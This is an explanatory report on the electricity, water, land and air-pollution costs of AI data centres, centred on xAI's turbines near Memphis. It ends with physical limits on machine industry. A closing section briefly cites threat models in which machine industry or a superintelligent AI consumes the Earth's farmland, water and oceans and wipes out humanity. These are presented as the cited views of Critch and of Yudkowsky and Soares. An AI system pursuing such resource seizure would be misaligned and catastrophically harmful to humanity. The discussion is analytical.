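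Average power is hard to estimate because a server that answers users' questions spends much of its time waiting. If a server draws 8 kilowatts (kW) when busy and 2 kW when idle, and is busy 20% of the time, it averages 3.2 kW. If it draws 3 kW when idle and is busy 30% of the time, the average rises to 4.5 kW. Smith and colleagues found little measured data on idle power or the share of time servers are busy, and industry experts gave them conflicting answers about idle power. A similar change in their assumptions adds 133 TWh to the 2030 forecast, more than two-thirds of what all American data centres used in 2024.

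Past forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2007, Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and might pass 100 TWh by 2011, but they used only about 70 TWh in 2014 because servers became more efficient and companies shared them better. In early 2024, the IEA projected that data centres and cryptocurrency would use 620 to 1,050 TWh worldwide in 2026, and the upper end now looks far too high. Growth in 2025 did match the projection in the IEA's report from that year.

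The forecast in Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, December 2024) has held up fairly well. Consumption in 2024 was at the low end of its range, and the new forecast for 2028 is in the middle. The forecasts agree even though analysts have cut their estimates of how many AI chips companies will install in 2030 by as much as half, as they also now expect each chip to use more power.

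The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has raised its forecast of data centres' electricity use by about 60% in two years. It now expects them to take up to 17% of American electricity in 2030 and as much as 59% of Virginia's, according to Energy Central's *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States was about 430 TWh, a third below Berkeley Lab's new one, although the two used similar methods. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about how many chips will arrive.

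Lists of proposed projects are a much worse guide, because many of the projects will never be built and some developers apply in several places for a single data centre. The IET reports that 140 planned data centres in Britain could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. In Texas, where peak demand has never exceeded 85 GW, the queue of large customers waiting for a grid connection grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026.

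### Who pays for the new power

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills. For example, a grid with yearly costs of $100 million that sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours would charge an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 500 gigawatt-hours and the grid can supply this from spare capacity for an extra $20 million, the average price falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $80 million on power plants and lines, the average rises to 12 cents. Charging the data centre the whole $80 million would keep everyone else at 10 cents.

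E3 (2026) describes the same opposing effects in an analysis of rates at Dominion, Virginia's largest utility. With fewer data centres, Dominion would have needed to invest less, but its other customers would have paid a larger share of the remaining costs. The analysis bears the name of CloudHQ, a data centre company with a stake in its conclusions.

Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in electricity prices than others, largely because more customers shared the fixed costs. Storms, wildfires, gas prices and the replacement of old lines explained many of the increases elsewhere. But most of that growth in demand happened while grids still had spare capacity.

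The best evidence of harm comes from PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–2025 to $270 for 2025–2026. American Action Forum reports that data centres contributed to this 833% increase. The increase would add about $18 a month to the bill of a household that draws 2.5 kW at the peak, if suppliers passed it on in full.

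PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centres. But power plants were also closing, new ones were waiting years to connect to the grid, and PJM had changed its rules to give gas plants less credit for reliability. Data centres would have raised the price much less if new plants could have connected quickly.

Axios' *Virginia's electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025) reports that household electricity prices in Virginia rose by about 3% between May 2024 and May 2025, less than the national rise of about 6.5%. This comparison cannot test the effect of the higher auction price, which took effect only in June 2025.

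JLARC concluded in 2024 that Virginia's data centres were paying their share of costs at the time. It also estimated that unchecked growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *Three Things Everyone Needs to Know About Data Centers in Virginia* uses Dominion's own plan to report that the average bill would rise from $159 a month to between $255 and $308 by 2035 if data centres do not pay their share. Bills also rise for other reasons, so that increase does not measure the cost of data centres alone. From January 2027, Virginia will put very large customers in a separate rate class to protect households from some of these costs.

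### Homes that had to wait for a connection

In west London, data centres have competed directly with homes for electricity. In 2022, the Greater London Authority warned developers that new housing in Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow might have to wait until 2035 for a grid connection. Data centres had reserved much of the remaining capacity along the M4 motorway, where the main fibre-optic cables run.

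Electricity network companies allocated capacity in order of application, not by price, and the data centres had applied before the homebuilders. Many data centres had also reserved more capacity than they were using. Network companies later found ways to connect smaller housing schemes sooner, partly by managing the unused reservations. Sharing capacity under a better rule eased the shortage without a new power station.

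### Water on site and at the power plant

Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, aquifer or pipe. Consumption is the part that does not return to the same source, usually because it evaporates. A power station may withdraw a lot of river water and return nearly all of it, slightly warmer. A cooling tower at a data centre withdraws much less but evaporates most of it.

America's largest water users rank differently by withdrawal than by consumption. In 2015, power stations withdrew about 500 billion litres a day and consumed about 3% of it. Irrigated farms withdrew about 450 billion litres a day and consumed about 62% of it, mostly through evaporation from soil and leaves.

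Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, roughly what the country's irrigation consumes in six hours. Producing their electricity consumed about 800 billion litres more, or about three days of irrigation.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. It includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. That evaporation would continue if every data centre closed, and the reservoirs also serve farms, towns and flood control. In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres of water worldwide, which is less than Berkeley Lab's total for the United States alone, so the two estimates must use different rules about what to count.

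A large data centre can still strain a small town's water supply. Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water consumed in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. The city went to court to keep the figure from a newspaper before agreeing to release it in 2022. Google had promised to pay for new wells and pipes, so the town also gained some supply.

Evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot days, when rivers are low and residents are watering their gardens. A data centre's average yearly use can therefore look low even if the town's pumps cannot meet demand in summer. About two-thirds of the American data centres built or put into development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, according to a 2025 Bloomberg analysis. In 2024, a Chilean environmental court told Google to reconsider how its planned data centre in Santiago would affect a shrinking aquifer. Google dropped the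 design and said it would use air cooling, which needs far less water but generally more electricity.

Claims that data centres have dried up or ruined household water supplies are harder to confirm. A couple near a Meta data centre in Georgia said sediment had damaged their well after construction began in 2018. Meta commissioned a groundwater study that found no connection. JLARC found most of Virginia's data centres used no more water than a large office building, although a few used far more.

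Replacing an irrigated field with a data centre can save water. At the average on-site rate from the 2023 estimates, a data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts (MW) would consume about 330 million litres a year. Farmers in the Arizona desert use that much on about 18 hectares of alfalfa, which is grown to feed cattle. But a farmer can stop irrigating a field during a drought, while a data centre still needs water to cool its servers.

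### Land that farmers and homebuilders lost

AI campuses can cover hundreds of hectares. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, occupies about 490 hectares of former cornfields and should draw 2.2 GW when complete, or about 4.5 MW per hectare. Meta is building another on about 900 hectares of former farmland in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

Data centres still take up little land nationally. Smith and colleagues calculate that American data centres will need 148 GW of grid connections in 2030. At 4.5 MW per hectare, they would cover about 33,000 hectares, an area equal to 0.02% of the country's cropland. According to the American Farmland Trust, housing and other development took or broke up that much American farmland about every six weeks between 2001 and 2016.

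Few other buyers can compete with data centre developers for the land they want. In 2025, Amazon paid about $700 million for 78 hectares in Bristow, Virginia. The seller, the homebuilder Stanley Martin, had planned to build about 500 houses there before it obtained permission for data centres instead. Amazon's price was about $9 million a hectare, or $1.4 million for each house once planned there.

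In the same county, owners of farms and rural homes near the Manassas battlefield asked the authorities to rezone more than 800 hectares for data centres. Developers had offered some of them around $2.5 million a hectare. The county agreed in 2023, but a judge cancelled the decision in August 2025 because officials had not given the public proper notice.

Owners can also refuse to sell. Mervin Raudabaugh, a farmer in his eighties in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, turned down more than $15 million for 105 hectares. He instead sold the development rights to a conservation trust for about $2 million, so the land must remain a farm after he dies. This had much the same effect as Korinek's "human reservation", but it depended on one man's willingness to give up about $13 million.

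Developers can offer so much for land because it is a tiny part of their costs. A new AI data centre costs roughly $40–50 million per megawatt, including its computers, so a hectare with 4.5 MW of capacity holds about $200 million of equipment and buildings. Good Iowa farmland costs about $28,000 a hectare. Amazon paid over 300 times that in Bristow, and even at that price land would make up less than 5% of the total cost.

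### What one hectare can yield

A rough calculation shows how differently the market values food and computing. It uses a hectare of good land in the American Midwest and makes the following assumptions:

- The hectare produces 12.5 tonnes of maize a year, with 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, and the crop sells for about $165 a tonne.
- A person eats 2,500 kilocalories a day, all from the maize.
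- Solar panels on the hectare produce 900 megawatt-hours a year, which sell for $40 each.
- An AI server with eight processors draws just over 4 kW on average, close to Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2026, and cooling and other overheads add 14%.
- Each processor earns $2 an hour and has a paying customer 70% of the time.
- The grid supplies the servers at night and takes back the same amount of energy by day, at no charge.

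| Use of the hectare | What it supports | Yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Maize that people eat directly | About 48 people | About $2,100 |
| Solar power for the grid | An average of about 103 kW | About $36,000 |
| Solar power for AI servers | About 22 servers with 176 processors | About $2.2 million |

The server income is revenue before costs. At $300,000 each, the servers would cost $6.6 million, or about $1.3 million a year over a five-year life, not counting buildings, staff and networking. But even 1% of the server income would be ten times what the maize sells for, so a company could pay far more rent than a farmer while spending only a small share of its income.

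The number of people is a maximum, because a diet of maize alone would make anyone ill and most Midwestern maize goes to animals or fuel. The world has about five people for each hectare of cropland. The number of servers could also be much lower, since the hectare could power only six if they all ran at their full load of 14 kW.

The panels fill this hectare, so the servers would need separate land. A hectare of data centre at the density of Amazon's Indiana site, drawing half its grid connection's capacity on average, would need about 22 hectares of panels. Meeting the whole American forecast of 649 TWh with solar power would take about 720,000 hectares, equal to just under 0.5% of the country's cropland. Many of the panels could go on desert or rooftops. Developers who burn gas instead need far less land but add to air pollution.

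Even if servers earn a thousand times as much as maize, they have not replaced it because land does not currently limit their growth. The IEA describes shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, which more farmland would not relieve. Demand for processors at $2 an hour is also limited. Korinek's model would be a better description if factories overcame those shortages and demand for computing kept growing, because land or energy would then be the scarce input.

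### Competition between people, so far

The farmers and homebuilders who sold their land could spend the money on food or another house. The IEA reports that the largest AI providers roughly tripled their active users in a year and grew their revenue fivefold. Much of that revenue comes from companies, but most of those companies sell to people, so Alexander's chain of demand still ends with human customers. A data centre would close if it lost all of them.

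Today's data centres compete for electricity, water and land on behalf of some people, to the detriment of others. A family waiting for a flat in west London gets no share of the profits from the data centre ahead of it in the queue for a grid connection, and a tenant farmer cannot sell the land to Amazon. Both still have votes, and the courts, councils and regulators they depend on can still change who gets the connection, the water or the land.

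## Pollution from data centres and the political response

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some companies burn gas for power nearby instead, and the neighbours breathe the exhaust. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, the capacity of gas plants being developed in the US to directly power data centres nearly doubled, to 189 GW. The best-documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, which has run dozens of gas turbines at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee.

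### The first turbines in Memphis

xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in southwest Memphis in September 2024. The gas turbines there started up before the company had applied for air permits, and their number peaked at 35, according to NCRC's *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk’s xAI Economic Growth Claims*. The nearest neighbourhood is Boxtown, which formerly enslaved people founded and where about 90% of residents are Black. Environmental Health News' *Elon Musk’s Memphis AI hub operates gas turbines without air permits* puts the turbines' output of nitrogen oxides at roughly 1,100 to 1,800 tonnes a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles.

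The county health department reported no environmental concerns in mid-2025 and then issued a permit for 15 turbines. Researchers at the University of Memphis also found little harm. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues modelled the company's reported emissions and estimated that fine particles nearby would rise by about 1%, in an area already above the national limit. Satellite readings showed no significant change in fine particles, and two days of ground measurements roughly matched the model.

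TIME, however, reported a jump in peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which a doctor in South Memphis called alarming. Both findings could be right, because nitrogen dioxide can spike for a few hours without much effect on the average level of particles. Batbaatar and colleagues also warned that their results would not hold if the company changed its equipment.

### A much larger fleet across the state line

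In July 2025, an xAI subsidiary acquired land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, across the border in Tennessee. Four days after xAI announced its plans, Mississippi state regulators exempted the company's turbines from air permits in a two-paragraph letter, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The regulators called the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Each turbine weighs more than 90 tonnes and is about 30 metres long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

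| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | The state's exemption is in force |
| December 2025 | 27, with about 0.5 GW of capacity | None |
| March 2026 | 27 | The state approves a separate plant with 41 permanent turbines |
| May 2026 | About 1.5 GW | None |
| July 2026 | About 1.8 GW | A state order bars new units and sets dates for the others to leave |

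Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, reports that the permit for the permanent plant came a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. The timing alone does not show that the meeting influenced the decision.

Some homes are half a mile from the turbines, and an elementary school is a mile away. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes a nurse who wears earplugs at night because of the noise, and a couple who invite relatives over less often because they fear for their health. Other residents have sued separately over the noise and the drop in their homes' value, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

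### What the satellites detected

The nearest government monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 km from the turbines, so Qiang and colleagues measured the gas with two satellites. They compared the amount within 5 km of the turbines with the amount 10 to 20 km away, then checked how the difference had changed since the same days in 2024 and 2025.

From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. The increase was more unusual than any other at 656 American urban locations since 2020, and it was larger in August and September. It grew as more turbines arrived, shifted with the wind and weakened with distance from them. Two nearby power plants could have caused the increase only if they had emitted about 75 times as much as they did.

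About 116,000 people live where the increase was greatest. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbine fleet emits about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year and causes about four premature deaths, which they value at $49 million. Other models and assumptions raise the estimate to between five and nine deaths. These estimates include only deaths from the fine particles that form from nitrogen oxides. They leave out the effects of soot from the turbines, ozone, and asthma caused by nitrogen oxides themselves. About 82% of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, which allowed the turbines.

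Selective catalytic reduction, a standard control, would prevent most of this harm. It mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of xAI's units have it. The others produced 78% of the fleet's electricity from April to July but 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Fitting the control to them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

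Whether the control seems worth buying depends on whose health counts and for how long. From the study's ratios, $100 spent on it for a new turbine would avoid roughly this much harm:

| Harm counted | Over a one-year stay | Over a 30-year life |
|---|---|---|
| In all states | $18 | $149–162 |
| In Mississippi only | $3 | $27–29 |

People in Memphis breathe the fumes but cannot vote in Mississippi, so the state regulators' decision fits Boyce's rule, in which officials give some people's losses less weight than others'. There is no evidence that the regulators made this calculation.

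### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters when regulators do not act. In April 2026 the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary for running turbines without permits. It asked the court to halt the turbines until the companies had permits and proper pollution controls.

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. ESG Dive reports that a Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four leading AI systems able to support national security work. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, had already urged the federal government to step in.

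Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled on 19 October that it could not end the case on its own. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government had that power. On 30 October, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" and that the state's letter did not bind the court. She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

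The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year could cost about $45 million, roughly the price of building one megawatt of AI data centre capacity. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year. An order to switch off the turbines would probably worry xAI more than a $45 million fine, since it built them to save time.

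The state's order requires most units without the catalytic control to leave between March and July 2027, after nearly two years of pollution at the site. Permission for the units with the control expires earlier, at the end of 2026. Unless the state changes these dates, the fleet will emit about 16% more nitrogen oxides per unit of capacity in January 2027 than in December 2026.

### Health costs across the United States

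Most data centres use the grid, so their pollution comes from power plants that may be far away. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024; revised 2026), originally titled *The Unpaid Toll*, estimates the nationwide cost of this pollution.

The study divides the country into 14 electricity regions, calculates the share of each region's electricity that data centres use, and attributes the same share of the pollution from that region's power plants to them. A government model called COBRA then estimates where the pollution travels, how many people it harms and the monetary cost of that harm. The study also includes emissions from backup diesel generators, assuming they run at a tenth of the permitted level.

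| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (TWh) | 176 | 325 | 580 |
| Premature deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Health cost | $6.7 billion | $11.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Share of health costs from all stationary fuel burning | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Uncertainty about how deadly fine particles are widens the range of estimated costs for 2028 to between $9 billion and $26 billion. Berkeley Lab's latest forecast of electricity use is about midway between the two growth scenarios, which would put the cost at around $16 billion.

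The method has several weaknesses, some of which Han and colleagues acknowledge. COBRA's projections of power plant emissions assume the regulations of May 2018. Regional averages also do not show the effect of opening one more data centre. The harm would be greater than average if an old coal plant ran more to supply it, and smaller if the data centre's owner paid for a wind farm that would not otherwise be built. The estimates leave out companies' purchases of clean energy and chip factories. They are useful for judging the size of the problem, but not for attributing a particular death to a particular data centre.

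Some of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. People in those counties have no vote on whether a Virginia county approves another data centre.

Pollution from Virginia's diesel backup generators costs households most in Fairfax City, Falls Church and Montgomery County, Maryland, prosperous places near Washington where many senior officials live. This is one of the few cases in which national decision-makers are exposed to the pollution themselves, but the estimated cost is less than $100 a year per household, probably too little for most of them to notice.

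### Coal plants and climate promises

Data centres' demand for electricity is also keeping old power plants open. Omaha's public utility had planned to stop burning coal at its North Omaha plant in 2023 but postponed this to 2026, partly because replacement gas plants were late and demand was growing, much of it from data centres. In 2025, Georgia's regulators let the state's largest utility run coal units for longer as it prepared to supply new data centres. The federal government ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open that May, eight days before it was due to close. The government cited a risk of power shortages across the region, so data centres were at most one cause.

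Technology companies' emissions have risen despite their climate targets. Google had aimed to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but by 2024 they had risen by 51%. Microsoft promised in 2020 that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emitted, but by 2024 its emissions had risen by 23%. Much of the increase at both companies came from suppliers and construction. Google reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024, but that emissions from their energy use fell by 12% because it had bought more clean power.

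Data centre executives have a weaker personal reason to limit climate damage than they would to limit local smoke, because climate damage arrives slowly and one company's cuts would barely reduce the harm to them.

### Neighbours who say no

Local opposition has stopped or delayed many projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data centres that opponents had helped block or delay over about two years to March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in the following three months. The totals depend on the prices developers announced, and a delayed project may still go ahead.

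In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. In a poll by the news site Heatmap that September, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. By February 2026, legislators in at least six states, including New York and Georgia, had proposed statewide pauses on new data centres.

Health estimates can influence these decisions. In the Harvard Chan School interview *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, the researcher Michael Cork says his analysis shaped the debate before planners in Fluvanna County, Virginia, recommended rejecting a larger gas plant. Cork also led a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center that put the yearly harm from xAI's permanent turbines at $30–44 million (*New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution*, 2026). The centre represents the NAACP against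 xAI, so it had an interest in the result.

Opponents sometimes make a project cleaner without stopping it. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a data centre known as Project Blue, which would have used the desert city's water. The council then required very large new water users to seek its approval. The developer continued outside the city limits with a design that uses far less water for cooling.

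### Protecting household electricity can make the air worse

Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator cut power to large new customers, including data centres, in an emergency before it cuts off homes. Ireland's energy regulator decided the same year that new data centres must provide generators or batteries able to match their demand. In 2026, technology companies made a non-binding pledge at the White House to supply their own power, according to Parameter.

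These measures protect households from competition for electricity, but they can worsen the air those households breathe. A data centre that loses grid power in a Texas emergency will usually start its diesel generators, and a company that must supply its own power may choose gas turbines, as xAI did. According to a Virginia report cited by Han and colleagues, northern Virginia's backup generators could emit more than half as much nitrogen oxide in a long regional blackout as the region normally produces in a year from all sources. Rules on electricity therefore need to be combined with limits on exhaust or the use of batteries.

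US federal policy has mostly favoured building quickly. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power plants that serve them. Federal standards published in January 2026 allow new temporary turbines to emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million, while the permit for xAI's permanent plant sets a limit of 2 parts per million.

### The industry's case

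xAI's supporters in Memphis argued that its turbines were legal, temporary and barely polluting. The measurements in Memphis give them some support, though those in Southaven do not. Even there, the comparison with the grid is closer than the nitrogen oxides suggest. Counting sulphur dioxide and soot as well, Qiang and colleagues find that the fleet does about as much harm per megawatt-hour as grid power, because the grid still includes coal plants. Turbines with catalytic controls would do less. Gas plants beside data centres could therefore make the air cleaner overall if their owners installed the controls, though the remaining pollution would fall on different people.

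Data centres also pay for public services. JLARC examined Virginia counties and cities with established data centres and found that the centres provided up to 31% of local government revenue. Data centres need few workers once they are built, so the tax income is often worth more to a community than the permanent jobs. Governor Reeves had announced that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in Southaven.

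Companies can also reduce pollution by choosing where to run their software. Han and colleagues simulated shifting work among one technology company's 13 American data centre locations, towards those where electricity did the least harm. Estimated health costs fell by about a quarter, and the electricity bill fell slightly. The simulation assumed that each site had room for 50% more work, which is less likely while computing is scarce. Better chips and software also save energy. Google said in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 33 times less energy than a year earlier, but the company's total electricity use kept growing.

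AI might also prevent more pollution than it causes. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications, such as tools that run factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. It expected data centres' own emissions to stay below 1.5% of the energy sector's total. But the agency found that such wide use was not guaranteed, whereas the turbines in Southaven are already running. AI that helps doctors find new treatments could likewise save many more lives than the turbines' pollution takes. That would be a good reason to build data centres, but it would not justify running them without a pollution control that is worth its price over a turbine's lifetime.

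### Whose exposure restrains the builders

The decisions in Southaven came mostly from people who live elsewhere. The NAACP's complaint lists California and Texas as the principal places of business of xAI and its subsidiary, and Mississippi's regulators work in Jackson, about 300 km to the south. The people making these decisions need not have wished the neighbours harm, but they had little reason to worry about breathing the exhaust themselves. The fleet grew from 18 turbines to more than 50 in under a year.

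The resistance came from residents who breathed the exhaust and could sue in federal court. Elsewhere, neighbours have used elections, planning hearings and their ownership of land. People's exposure to pollution therefore still restrains the builders, but mainly when those people have legal or political power over them. This safeguard is weaker than it would be if the builders protected the air for their own sake, and it can fail even while many people still breathe that air.

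Pollution from data centres could become harder to challenge. If the Justice Department won the power to end citizens' lawsuits, people in Memphis would lose one of their few ways to challenge a plant that Mississippi had approved. Companies can also bring in mobile turbines within months, while Delaware and Maryland waited about two years for a decision on their petitions against pollution from other states. A town that depends on a data centre for much of its budget may hesitate to sue the centre's owner, and residents without an air monitor nearby may not know what they are breathing.

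A court can fine a company or order it to stop whether people or software manage it, so automation alone would not remove this restraint. The greater risk is that governments come to need AI more than they need the people who live near data centres. In the Southaven case, the federal government has already argued that the military's need for Grok should outweigh the residents' lawsuit. Judges will find that argument harder to reject as more government work depends on AI.

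## Calculations of how far machine industry could grow before the Earth became unlivable

Pollution from data centres in the United States is estimated to kill hundreds of people a year, so machine industry would have to grow enormously before it endangered everyone. Critch's scenarios end with the loss of farmland, drinking water and oxygen but include no quantities. Rough calculations of those quantities suggest that heat and lost farmland would threaten people long before a lack of oxygen did.

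### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use soon becomes heat, whatever work it does first. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses IEA figures to put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts (TW). *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) put it at 12 TW in 1998, so energy use has grown by about 2% a year since then.

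The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so today's energy use adds about 0.04 watts of heat to each. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 watts per square metre that greenhouse gases from human activity add. Adding a full watt per square metre would take 510 TW, 26 times today's use. Energy use would reach that level in about 110 years if it grew 3% a year, and in under five years if it doubled every year.

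A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, so the Earth would warm until the heat going out matched the heat coming in. Balbi and Lingam's model gives the warming as:

Warming = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

Q is waste heat in watts per square metre, 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in watts per square metre, averaged over its whole surface.

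| Average warming | Waste heat per square metre | Total energy use | Multiple of today's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 1 watt | 510 TW | 26 |
| 6 °C | 20 watts | 10,400 TW | 520 |
| 12 °C | 42 watts | 21,500 TW | 1,100 |
| 42 °C | 172 watts | 88,000 TW | 4,400 |

Balbi and Lingam treat warming of 6 °C as a point at which ecosystems might collapse worldwide, and warming of 42 °C as roughly the point at which the Earth would begin to lose its oceans to space. Warming of 12 °C would make most places where people now live too hot for the human body. They calculate that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, a planet like the Earth becomes uninhabitable less than 1,000 years after growth begins.

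The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out effects such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of the climate's sensitivity implies about 0.8 °C of warming for each added watt per square metre. At that rate, 6 °C of warming would take only about 200 times today's energy use. The oceans would delay the warming. If the top 100 metres of the sea had to warm up first, temperatures would lag roughly two years behind energy use that doubled every year.

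Waste heat also stays concentrated near its source at first. If machines released 510 TW on 1% of the world's land, they would add about 340 watts to each square metre there, more than the average square metre of the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Industrial regions could become deadly while the global average temperature had hardly changed.

More efficient machines would only postpone the problem. If every task needed half as much energy, growth of 3% a year would cancel the saving in 23 years, and yearly doubling would cancel it in one. Machines could also offset their heat by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, but offsetting 42 watts per square metre would mean blocking about 18% of the sunlight that now warms the planet, which would leave less for crops and solar panels.

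Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. But they apply this growth rate to all energy use, when only data centres have reached it. Data centres growing at that rate from today's 55 gigawatts would take about a century to produce as much heat on their own. The calculation also starts from about −18 °C, the temperature of an Earth without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real temperature shortens the 67 years only to about 62, because with such fast growth even a large error in the heat limit changes the time by only a few years.

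### Sunlight on the ground and power from elsewhere

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than most other power sources because the Earth would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Suppose a square metre of grass receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight, reflects 40 and absorbs 160. A dark solar panel in its place might reflect 20 watts and absorb 180, turning 40 of those into electricity. The electricity becomes heat wherever someone uses it, so the total heat is 180 watts, 20 more than from the grass.

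A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 100 watts of heat to the Earth for every 40 watts of electricity it supplied. Supplying the same 40 watts with power beamed from space would add at least 40 watts of heat, plus any losses at the receiver, because that energy would otherwise have missed the Earth.

The advantage depends on where the panels go. Pale desert sand might reflect 60 of the 200 watts, so covering it with panels would add 40 watts of heat, as much as the electricity they produced. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels that turned all the light they absorbed into useful energy would add only 30% as much heat as other sources. They describe this as a lower limit because real panels are much less efficient.

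Ground-based solar power is also limited, because the Earth intercepts only about 173,000 TW of sunlight. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that a planet completely covered in perfectly black panels would warm by about 27 °C. Solar-powered machines could still make the Earth unlivable, but they would run short of land first.

### Machines that eat the living world

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas applied heat limits to a more extreme hypothetical case, in which microscopic robots turn living matter into copies of themselves. If heat and travel time were no obstacle, one robot and its descendants, each copying itself every 100 seconds, could convert all life on Earth in about two hours.

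Freitas estimated that building each kilogram of robots would release around 100 megajoules of heat. Converting all living matter into robots would release as much energy as people now use in about 800 years. To keep the warming to about 4 °C, the conversion would have to take about 20 months. If the robots worked faster, the Earth would become hotter and people would notice sooner, which Freitas hoped would give them time to respond. He saw 100 °C as a possible limit for the robots too, because boiling would remove the liquid water that their chemistry might need.

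The 20-month figure depends on how efficient the robots are. If they released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the final doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the Earth's water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. McCluskey (2000), replying on a mailing list, questioned whether all the heat would force the robots to work at higher temperatures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite Freitas's paper in the online notes to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which a superintelligent AI boils the oceans by using them as coolant. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the specific technologies speculative but think it safer to predict that a superintelligence would work close to the limits of physics. In another note, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they predict that if people rush to build such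 an AI, it will most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity.

Boiling away the oceans would take about 3.6 × 10^27 joules, or nearly six million years of energy use at today's rate. If energy use doubled every year and no heat escaped into space, the oceans would boil away in about 22 years, and the heat would kill people roughly a decade before that. By the time the oceans were gone, the machines would be using about 450 times as much power as the Earth intercepts from the Sun, so they would need fusion or energy from space.

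### Why oxygen would last

Freitas estimates that the atmosphere contains 1.1 × 10^18 kg of oxygen. His figures for burning sugar work out to about 15 megajoules released per kilogram of oxygen consumed. If all the world's energy came from combustion, it would use about 42 billion tonnes of oxygen a year, and the atmosphere's supply would last about 26,000 years.

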